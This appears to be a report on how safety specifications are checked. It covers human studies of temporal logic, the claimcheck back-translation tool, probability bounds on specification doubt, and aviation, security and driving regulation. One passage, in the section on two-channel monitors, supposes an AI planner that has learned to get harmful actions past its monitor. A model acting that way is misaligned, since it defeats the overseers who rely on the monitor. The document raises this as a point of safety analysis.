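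Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to call specifications valid whether or not they were. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but mostly wrong about those that allowed the player to lose, which a safety reviewer most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. Siu and colleagues also found signs of a similar bias when they reanalysed part of the data from Greenman and colleagues.

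Presenting the specification as English text or as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. That group had only 13 people, so its results are less certain.

Siu's group also searched ten years of papers for claims that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers that made the claim, none of which had tested it on anyone except the authors.

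In a follow-up experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications for a similar game were valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. One of these two groups also had software that checked whether each route met the specification.

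| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and all three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The 65% does not show an improvement over the earlier experiment, because participants there chose from three answers instead of two. The figures exclude eight participants who had stopped making an effort.

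Drawing routes may have helped so little because three winning routes do not show whether a losing one exists. One participant imagined that the robot wanted to be caught and looked for ways the specification would allow this, which is a much better way to test a safety rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software find them automatically.

Both experiments used an artificial game and mostly untrained people, who had a single session to learn. Engineers who know their system well and work on it for months should do better. But the game had a clear definition of winning, and the specifications were short. A reviewer of a real system may have to judge a much longer specification against a goal nobody has defined precisely.

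### Translating the formula back into English

If people read formulas badly, an AI system might read them instead. The simplest method is to show a language model the requirement and the formula and ask whether they match. But a model that has just read "stop for pedestrians" may read that requirement into the formula and overlook what is missing. Amster and colleagues built *claimcheck* to avoid this problem. One model translates the formula into English without seeing the requirement. A second model, the judge, compares the translation with the requirement without seeing the formula.

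In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the contract removes the last element. The first model describes the contract accurately, and the judge detects that this description and the requirement refer to opposite ends of the list.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. Of these, 362 were contracts for short Dafny programs, and the rest were mathematics competition problems written in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. Each defective pair was made by altering either the requirement or the formal statement, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. A tool could score well on such data just by detecting which formulas look edited, so they included 1,029 formulas that they had rewritten without changing the meaning.

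The score is *macro recall*, the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the tool accepts and the percentage of defective pairs it rejects. A tool that accepts everything scores 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both sides | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
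| *claimcheck*, with the formula also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| *claimcheck* | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the judge in *claimcheck* receives the same list. The two-step method gains 4.2 to 6.0 points over that row. When Amster and colleagues gave the first model the requirement, which the method normally withholds, the share of defective pairs that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

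Most of the gain comes from accepting more of the faithful pairs, which saves engineers from false alarms but does not improve safety. For someone checking safety specifications, the share of defective pairs caught matters more than the average. On Lean, that share fell from 95.9% for the single model with the list to 88.4% for *claimcheck*, which missed almost three times as many defective pairs. On Dafny, it rose from 92.3% to 94.5%.

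The advantage also depends on the judge. In another test, the judge could see the formula as well as the translation. The weakest model gained up to 27 points over a single call. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call, and its score with *claimcheck* was within a point of its score with the list alone. The two-step design may become unnecessary as models improve.

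All 182 defective Dafny pairs still passed verification. Passing was a requirement of the original benchmark, so the figure does not measure how often wrong contracts pass verification in practice.

The test has other limits, most of which Amster and colleagues acknowledge. Every formula was short enough to read at a glance. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the defects were simple negations, which are easy to spot. Planted errors may also differ from those that AI systems make on their own. Mathesis, an earlier study, used formal statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Translating the statements back into English scored 0.65 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for a direct comparison.

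*claimcheck* would probably report no problem with the pedestrian rule, because the formula matches the requirement and the flaw is in the requirement itself. The first model might write, "Every time a pedestrian is ahead, the vehicle stops at that moment or later, with no limit on how much later." The judge would find that this agrees with the requirement, "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the vehicle eventually stops."

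### Hazards that nobody has stated

Suppose the engineers have now added a deadline for stopping. The car is crossing a railway line when a pedestrian steps into the road on the far side. The car stops in time to meet the specification, but it is on the track when a train arrives.

| Fault in the specification or model | Check that can find it |
|---|---|
| Two rules contradict each other on every journey | Consistency |
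| Two rules conflict when a lorry follows closely | Realizability |
| The detector never reports anyone | Vacuity |
| The car may stop far too late | Mutation, or comparison with a rule that has a deadline |
| The engineer left out "always" | *claimcheck*, or comparison with the correct rule |
| The detector misses people in wheelchairs | None, unless the model distinguishes people from detector reports |
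| The car may stop on a railway line | None, unless the model or another candidate includes railways |

Each method compares the specification with something people have already written, such as a requirement, a system, a model or another specification. If none of these mentions railways, the computer has nothing from which to infer the danger. Lahiri treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is right, but users may not know what could hurt them. Ball and Kupferman add that the designer, who often wrote the specification, has probably also overlooked any behaviour missing from it.

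Mutation is a partial exception. A computer that makes thousands of random changes may produce a journey nobody had imagined, and an engineer who looks at it may recognise a new hazard. But the changes can only involve things the model describes, so if the model leaves out railways, no journey can end on a railway track.

Engineers have to learn about new hazards from other sources, such as accident records, trials on real roads, or people who know the place and had no part in the design. The checks become useful again once somebody has named a hazard. For example, if an engineer adds the rule "never stop on a railway line", a realizability check will show that it conflicts with the pedestrian rule when the car is already on the crossing.

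### An experiment on specifications in use

IronSpec counted bugs, the human studies scored answers about a game, and *claimcheck* looked for planted errors. None of these studies tracked whether specifications that passed more checks led to fewer injuries once they were in use.

Researchers could start by collecting old versions of specifications that engineers later had to repair after something went wrong, along with similar specifications that have lasted for years. They would run every check on both kinds without knowing which was which, and see whether the checks flagged the ones that failed. This would take few resources, but it covers only faults that somebody eventually noticed. If the checker is a language model, researchers would also need to avoid famous cases, which may have been in its training data.

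A better experiment would record the results of the checks before measuring harm. Suppose 40 teams each write a specification for the same delivery robot. The researchers run all the checks and seal the results. For each specification, they then build a controller that delivers parcels as fast as the specification allows, so that it will exploit any gap. The robots work in a test town with dummies in place of people, where a separate group has staged hazards without telling the teams or the people who run the checks. The researchers count the harmful events in which a robot obeyed its specification.

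If passing the checks predicts safety, specifications with better results should lead to fewer such events, even among teams with equal experience. Forty specifications would be enough to detect only a fairly strong correlation, about 0.4. The researchers should report harm from hazards the teams had listed separately from harm from those they had not, because the checks could plausibly predict the first well and the second hardly at all, and a single total would hide this.

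To find out whether the checks *improve* safety, researchers would have to assign them to teams at random. Half the teams would receive the results and revise their specifications, while the other half would spend the same number of hours looking for new hazards. In a trial on real roads, if one group's cars caused 10 harmful events per million kilometres and the other's caused 5, each group would have to drive almost 5 million kilometres for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The distance would be even greater if the trial involved only a few specifications, because all the cars that share a specification also share its faults.

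## How doubt about the specification limits the guarantee

A specification can pass every check and still omit a hazard that nobody has thought of. Basic probability shows how much this possibility weakens a proof.

Suppose the maker of a household robot wants to limit the chance that it seriously injures somebody within a year. For this purpose, the specification is adequate if no robot that meets it would cause such an injury in the intended deployment. An injury then requires at least one of the following:

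- The specification is inadequate. Call the probability of this s.
- The world model is wrong about the home in a way that matters, with probability m.
- The robot violates the specification even though the specification is adequate and the model is right. The verifier has proved that the probability of this is at most v.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

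P(injury) ≤ s + m + v

This holds whether or not the faults are independent. If s is 0.01, m is 0.001 and v is one in a billion, the total is about 0.011. A stronger proof that reduced v to zero would leave the total at about 0.011, while halving s, the doubt about the specification, would bring it to about 0.006. One in a billion is also optimistic for v, because v includes the chance that the proof checker has a bug.

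The bound assumes that an inadequate specification always leads to an injury. If h is the chance that it does so within the year, the first term becomes s × h. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, similarly calculate the probability that software fails as the chance that it is faulty times the chance that faulty software fails. If h is 0.1, the total for the robot falls to about 0.002.

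However, the maker cannot assume that h is small. If the specification has no rule about hot pans, a robot that rarely cooks may never hurt anyone, but one that plans its movements to save time may carry a hot pan over the resident's head on its first day because that is the quickest route.

If 10,000 robots share this specification, with s at 0.01 and h at 0.1, this term adds an average of 10 injured households a year. But the likely outcomes are none if the specification is adequate and about 1,000 if it is not. The average doesn't show this difference, which is one reason to use societal risk curves.

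### When the world model may fail at any step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a short calculation for doubt about the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification relative to the model. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that takes one step a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is about 59%. To reach 99%, the modellers would have to reduce ε to about one in 52 million.

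The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has made no errors so far. If the modellers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they must use the weaker bound 1 − nε, which is about 47% here.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the calculation in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a guarantee can account for doubt about the model by becoming weaker as that doubt grows. Doubt about the specification needs separate treatment, because (1 − ε)ⁿ is only the probability of meeting the specification. If the specification has no rule about hot pans, that gap is there from the first step onward, however accurate the model is.

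### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers often back up a complex system with a simple one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Either can shut down the reactor. Assessors required the main system to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down.

If the backup also failed on one demand in 1,000, it would be tempting to multiply the two rates and claim one in a million. Experiments have shown that this is wrong for software, because a demand that is difficult for one program is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply legitimately. They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B, and ask for the probability that B is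 imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. They then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is their product, one in 100,000. Multiplying is valid if an assessor who knows both probabilities would learn nothing about whether A will fail on this demand from finding out that B is imperfect. That is plausible for a reactor, but less plausible for an AI planner that has learned to get its actions past a monitor, because a gap in the monitor makes the planner more likely to propose harmful actions that the monitor misses.

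In practice, assessors do not know the two probabilities and have to estimate them. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the assessors should also become more doubtful about B, which may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that both channels share a fault, and assume that the system is then certain to fail:

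P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

With C at one in 100,000 and the other values as before, the bound doubles to about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 each would cut their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above one in 100,000 because of C. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claimed failure probabilities below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence looks. For an AI planner and a monitor built on the same definition of harm, C includes the chance that the definition is wrong. If that chance is 1%, the monitor cannot bring this bound below 1%.

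An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a shared fault of this kind. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Whichever of two computers seemed healthier controlled the fuel pumps, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which had entered the requirements for the pumps and for the warnings. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, a property that comes directly from the argument that the aircraft is safe.

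A monitor can also work exactly as specified and make matters worse. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. The designers had specified that the system should treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the system reset and blanked the instruments. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if the property it checks is a poor sign of danger.

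### Where a probability of adequacy could come from

All these formulas require a number for the doubt about the specification. The maker could ask experts for one, but they have little practice in estimating it. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such values. Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the formal-methods users in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

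The record of similar products is a better source if there are enough such products. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. These rates could be calculated because there were many bridges and anyone could see which ones collapsed.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, calculate how much a developer's record should count. In their simplest example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the developer's process produces perfect systems at least 90% of the time. The example assumes that all imperfect systems fail equally often:

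| Earlier systems | Failure-free demands on each | How often an imperfect system fails | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.96% |

Adding systems helps far more than running more tests on each one, because 10,000 demands are enough to expose a system that fails once in 1,000. The last row is closer to the case of specifications, whose faults may take years to appear. The earlier systems must be similar to the new one, ideally from the same team using the same methods under similar conditions. A company may have a record of similar systems when it writes its tenth specification for a robot arm, but not when it writes its first definition of harm for a general-purpose assistant. Even for the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone will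 have 50 comparable systems.

### Learning from use without failures

The maker could also put the robot to work and count failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) models software in the usual way, as a series of independent trials with the same unknown chance of failure p. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, this falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. So about 3 million trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. A thousand robots that each serve three meals a day would take almost three years to serve that many meals, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. The million failure-free miles that Dalrymple and colleagues describe for a self-driving car give only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is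 below one in a million miles.

The trials also have to resemble real use, and somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens. Whoever counts the failures must look for harm directly instead of checking against the specification, because the specification may miss some harms. If the engineers at the chemical plant count only deaths on the site, 3 million trials will show no failures however many residents die at home.

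Failure-free use is more informative when combined with some initial confidence that the specification is adequate. Littlewood and Strigini describe how to do this for software without knowing how often a faulty program would fail, by assuming whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction. Applied to a specification that has come through a million uses without a failure, their method gives these lower limits:

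| Initial confidence that the specification is adequate | Chance that the next million uses are also free of failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | At least 83% |
| 90% | At least 97.4% |
| 99% | At least 99.75% |

In the middle row, the worst case is a specification that leads to harm about once in 1.4 million uses. At that rate, the flaw had about an even chance of escaping notice so far but is still frequent enough to matter later. With an initial doubt of 10%, a long clean record then leaves a 2.6% chance of failure over an equally long period. The calculation no longer applies if conditions change.

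### Arguing for what cannot be proved

Developers need somewhere to set out this evidence and explain why they consider it sufficient. In aviation and nuclear power they write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Some of the arguments are normative, which means that they appeal to what people ought to accept. For the household robot, the main claims might be:

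| Claim | Support | Reason to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot meets its specification in the model | A machine-checked proof | Somebody finds a bug in the proof checker |
| The model fits the homes where the robot works | Trials that compare its predictions with events | A resident installs a stairlift |
| The specification covers the serious hazards | Hazard analysis, accident records, review by carers | A robot hurts somebody without breaking a rule |
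| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by people with the authority to make it | Residents were not told about a known danger |

The proof supports only the first row. The third and fourth rows together form the argument that the specification is adequate, and an independent reviewer can challenge either one without finding a fault in the proof.

Lee and colleagues warn that traditional safety cases rely on engineers designing a system to precise requirements and then leaving it unchanged. Developers discover many of a modern AI model's abilities only after training it, and the company that supplies the model may update it without the robot maker's consent. A sound safety argument may therefore be out of date within months. Lee and colleagues want developers to keep the case connected to test results and monitoring, so that they revise it when the system changes.

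### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A sceptic can reasonably question what it means to say that a specification has a 1% chance of being inadequate. The figure expresses somebody's opinion, not a frequency observed among similar specifications. Multiplying or adding such figures can make them look like measurements.

A hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues themselves supports this objection. A nuclear operator and a regulator start from somewhat different beliefs and study the same 50 earlier systems, none of which failed. They end up with similar doubts about the developer's process, 0.0005 and 0.0012. Their calculations depend partly on an upper limit for the share of systems that could be imperfect and still pass all their tests. When the regulator raises this limit from about 1% to about 10%, its final doubt rises from 0.0012 to 0.11. The regulator is then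 slightly less confident than before it studied the 50 systems, when its doubt was 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues reply that stating the inputs is useful because it gives the regulator something to examine and shows where the operator and the regulator disagree. If an operator lists seven numbers, for example, the regulator can accept five and challenge two, and both can then look for evidence on those two.

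The reply justifies using the numbers to direct effort. If estimates of s range from 0.001 to 0.1, a verifier's bound of one in a billion is negligible next to any of them, so the next month's work should go into the specification. Using the numbers to show that a system meets a strict limit is much harder to defend. To claim a risk below one in a million, the robot's maker would need to show that s × h is also below one in a million, and neither expert opinion nor a short record of similar products can support that for a specification no one has used yet.

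## How regulators judge specifications in aviation, computer security and driving

Nobody can prove that the specification of a new aircraft, operating system or car is adequate, but all three go into use. The maker usually has to satisfy somebody outside the company first. How much of the specification that outsider examines varies a great deal:

| Field | Who writes the specification | Who examines it | By what criteria | What the certificate claims |
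|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Government agencies, or committees of governments, makers and laboratories | A licensed laboratory, under a national certification body | Every stated threat leads to an objective, and every objective to a requirement | The specification is sound in form, or a product meets it |
| Aviation | The manufacturer | The regulator, often through the manufacturer's own employees | Requirements are correct and complete, with more evidence for worse hazards | The design meets the safety rules and has no feature that makes it unsafe |
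| Driving | Governments, in a UN forum that carmakers attend | The same governments, before they vote | What a competent and careful driver could avoid | A type of vehicle meets the regulation |

### Evaluating a protection profile

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A group of buyers can describe what they need from a kind of product in a *protection profile*, a reusable specification that any maker can build to. The profile first sets out the security problem: threats, the buyers' policies, and assumptions about the product's surroundings. It then lists objectives that would solve the problem and detailed requirements that would achieve those objectives.

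A laboratory can evaluate a protection profile before any product exists, which makes this evaluation the closest existing model for certifying a safety specification on its own. ISO/IEC (2023) divides the evaluation into parts, including the security problem, objectives and requirements. The Common Criteria evaluation manual sets out the evaluator's steps.

A very small profile for the household robot might contain these entries:

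| Security problem | Objective | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: a stranger sends the robot commands over the internet | The robot obeys only registered users | The robot checks a secret key before every command |
| Threat: somebody alters the record of an accident | Nobody can change the record unnoticed | The robot adds a digital signature to each entry |
| Assumption: registered users wish the resident no harm | The household registers only people it trusts | None, because the household has to achieve this |

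The evaluator checks the links between the columns. Every threat must lead to at least one objective, and every objective must lead back to something in the first column. The profile's author must also explain why the objectives are enough to counter the threats, and why the requirements are enough to achieve the objectives. If the author had forgotten the digital signature, the evaluator would find an objective with no requirement and reject the profile.

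The profile would still pass even if a nephew with a key planned to rob the resident. The evaluator checks that the author has clearly stated the assumption about registered users and given the household a matching objective, but not whether the assumption holds in real households. Part 1 of the standard calls the security problem "axiomatic" and treats how authors arrive at it as out of scope.

Authors can therefore change what a certificate guarantees by changing an assumption. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2024) notes that the level of trust in administrators varies between profiles, which typically assume that administrators always follow the product's security policies. Two profiles could both pass evaluation even if only one protected a company from a corrupt administrator.

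### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at evaluation assurance level 4 (EAL4). The levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) repeats the warning that a higher level gives more confidence that a product performs as advertised, but does not mean that it provides more security. The advertised performance depends on the protection profile used in the evaluation.

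Microsoft had sponsored an evaluation against the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) from the Information Systems Security Organization, part of the US National Security Agency. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page, suggests that "CAPP/EAL4" is the most accurate way to write the result, since the level (EAL4) means little without the profile (CAPP). The page quotes the profile's statement that it suits a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security".

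The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro drew attention to this description in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003). Most people who used Windows 2000 connected it to the internet, where many hostile strangers made deliberate attempts to break in. Shapiro concluded that buyers could learn almost nothing from the certificate about safety under those conditions. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP, in an attack of a kind the certificate did not cover.

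The fault was a wrong assumption about attackers, as in the Needham-Schroeder protocol. The profile stated the assumption openly, but the evaluators had no authority to object to it. The assumption was reasonable for a well-run office with a closed network, so anyone who wanted to know whether the certificate was useful had to compare the profile with their own circumstances, which few buyers do.

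Reusing a profile also spreads its weaknesses. According to TaoSecurity, Microsoft products certified in 2005 had been evaluated against the same profile. But Shapiro could criticise the profile only because it was public, and his criticism applied to every product that relied on it. Since 2014, countries that recognise one another's certificates have favoured *collaborative* protection profiles, which committees of governments, makers and laboratories write together. A committee is more likely than a single agency to notice an unrealistic assumption, although the makers on it have an interest in requirements that their products already meet.

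### Requirements and software in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer writes most of its own specification, under general safety rules set by the regulator. Its engineers begin by listing what each function of the aircraft could do wrong and how bad the result would be. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
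| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

The engineers then write requirements that keep each failure within its limit. ARP4754, a guideline from the engineering body SAE International, describes how to validate these requirements by showing that they are correct and complete. Engineers can trace each requirement to the hazard or rule behind it, run simulations and tests, or compare the design with aircraft already in service. They must also write down their assumptions and show that they are reasonable. More severe hazards require more evidence and a reviewer who did not write the requirement, though that reviewer usually works for the same company.

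Software has its own guideline, DO-178C, which applies once engineers have decided what the system should do. Developers check that the software's requirements agree with the system's, and that the code agrees with the software's requirements. A supplement, DO-333, allows them to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show why their method of proof never accepts a false claim, and justify every assumption. Airbus has used proofs instead of some tests of individual program units on the A380.

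Aviation keeps validation and verification in separate documents. Only validation under ARP4754 can catch a wrong requirement, and it relies far more on judgement than verification does.

Machine learning blurs the division. Engineers who train a neural network to recognise a runway do not write down what a runway looks like, so the training data partly serve as the specification. DO-178C expects developers to trace code to requirements, which nobody can do for a network's millions of learned numbers. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one. It has applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them. In November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. A 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration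 (FAA) sets out principles and planned work but no detailed criteria for approval. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning, which was still a draft in late 2025.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tend to lift the nose when it is already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

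On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from such a sensor activated MCAS soon after take-off. As its specification required, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had raised it again. One aircraft crashed off Indonesia and the other in Ethiopia, and 346 people died.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed the function to depend on a single sensor. A rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled this out, because it would have meant that one broken sensor could destroy the aircraft.

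The lower rating rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and stop it, either by moving the tail back with a switch or by cutting off the motor that drives it. Official guidance allowed for a response within about four seconds. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

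Boeing had tried to confirm the assumption by moving the tail unexpectedly while pilots flew a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests did not include the broken sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies they were facing. The safety assessment needed evidence of how pilots react to that confusion, but the tests measured only how quickly they react to one clear fault.

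US law allows the FAA to delegate reviews to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. The FAA delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX this way, including the assessment that covered the flight-control software MCAS. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA's specialists did not learn of the change, which an outside reviewer might have noticed. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently, and that the documents the FAA received did not present MCAS as one complete function. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

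Delegation makes practical sense because the people who understand a new flight-control system best are mostly its designers, and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to repeat all their work. In a 2020 law, Congress kept delegation but limited it. Before delegating the assessment of a critical system, the FAA must now review and validate any assumptions about human behaviour itself. This directs the FAA's limited staff time to the kind of assumption that was wrong in the MCAS specification. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overpower it.

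### A rule for cars that cut in

Governments write some of the specifications for self-driving cars themselves. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without further input from the driver. One of its rules concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. Let v be the difference between the two speeds, in metres per second. The *time to collision* is the gap between the cars divided by v, or how long it would take them to collide if neither changed speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if

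time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The result is in seconds. The formula matches a car that carries on for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until both speeds are equal. During the delay the gap shrinks by 0.35v metres, and during braking by v²/12 metres. Dividing the total by v gives the formula. The rule applies at these thresholds:

| Speed difference | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
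| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 4 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 12 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40 m |

At a speed difference of 10 m/s, this rule therefore requires the automated car to avoid the collision only if the other driver leaves it more than about 1.2 seconds.

For the rule to apply, the other car must also keep a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement, which is taken when the outside of its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule therefore doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. For such cases, UNECE relies on a general duty not to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

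An annex to the regulation describes a simulated driver, competent and careful, who is used to decide which collisions are preventable. In the first of two models, this driver notices a cut-in once the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by about 17 metres from the time the driver has judged the risk until the speeds match, equivalent to a time to collision of 1.7 seconds. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.2 seconds in the rule, because the driver starts to react before the other car has crossed the line.

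The driver in the second model anticipates the danger and brakes gently in advance. Manufacturers and authorities may take guidance from either model, so they could disagree about whether a collision was preventable. UNECE also expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that the simulated driver could not.

Like the following distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the cut-in rule depends on a few chosen numbers, but national governments chose these in a UN committee, where others could contest them. Germany's *ALKS* (2020), short for Automated Lane Keeping Systems, presented the reasons for the cut-in requirement. Two days later, during the same week of meetings, *ALKS* (2020) from OICA, the international association of carmakers, proposed criteria. The committee then discussed the terms in the formula. Carmakers could therefore influence the specification, but each country's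 vote belonged to its government.

In a separate step, the manufacturer applies to a national authority for approval of the car, and a technical service examines its safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The approval states that this type of vehicle meets the regulation. An attached form lists the countries for which the manufacturer declares that the system has been assessed against local traffic rules, along with any restrictions. The technical service judges the car against the 1.2-second figure but has no role in deciding whether that figure is right.

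The rule could be this exact because the system is allowed only in narrow conditions. It may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version of the regulation also limited the system to 60 km/h. The limit is now 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes on its own when it needs to stop safely.

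### Self-driving on any road

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for cars that drive themselves without such narrow limits. The rules consist of a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in its text (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and a Global Technical Regulation for countries outside the UN system of mutual approvals, such as the United States (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). UN News (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure for UN Regulations, which gives countries six months to object.

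These rules contain far fewer numbers than Regulation 157. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the authorities judge whether its argument is convincing.

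The manufacturer is therefore again responsible for much of the specification, and the outside examiner has to judge claims about adequacy directly. This is harder than measuring a gap in metres, and not every country will do it before the cars are on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without prior government approval. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes the international motoring federation's advocacy director describing the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

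The committee also had to decide whom the rules protect. In May, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, so the committee kept the definition unchanged and agreed to return to the proposal in July.

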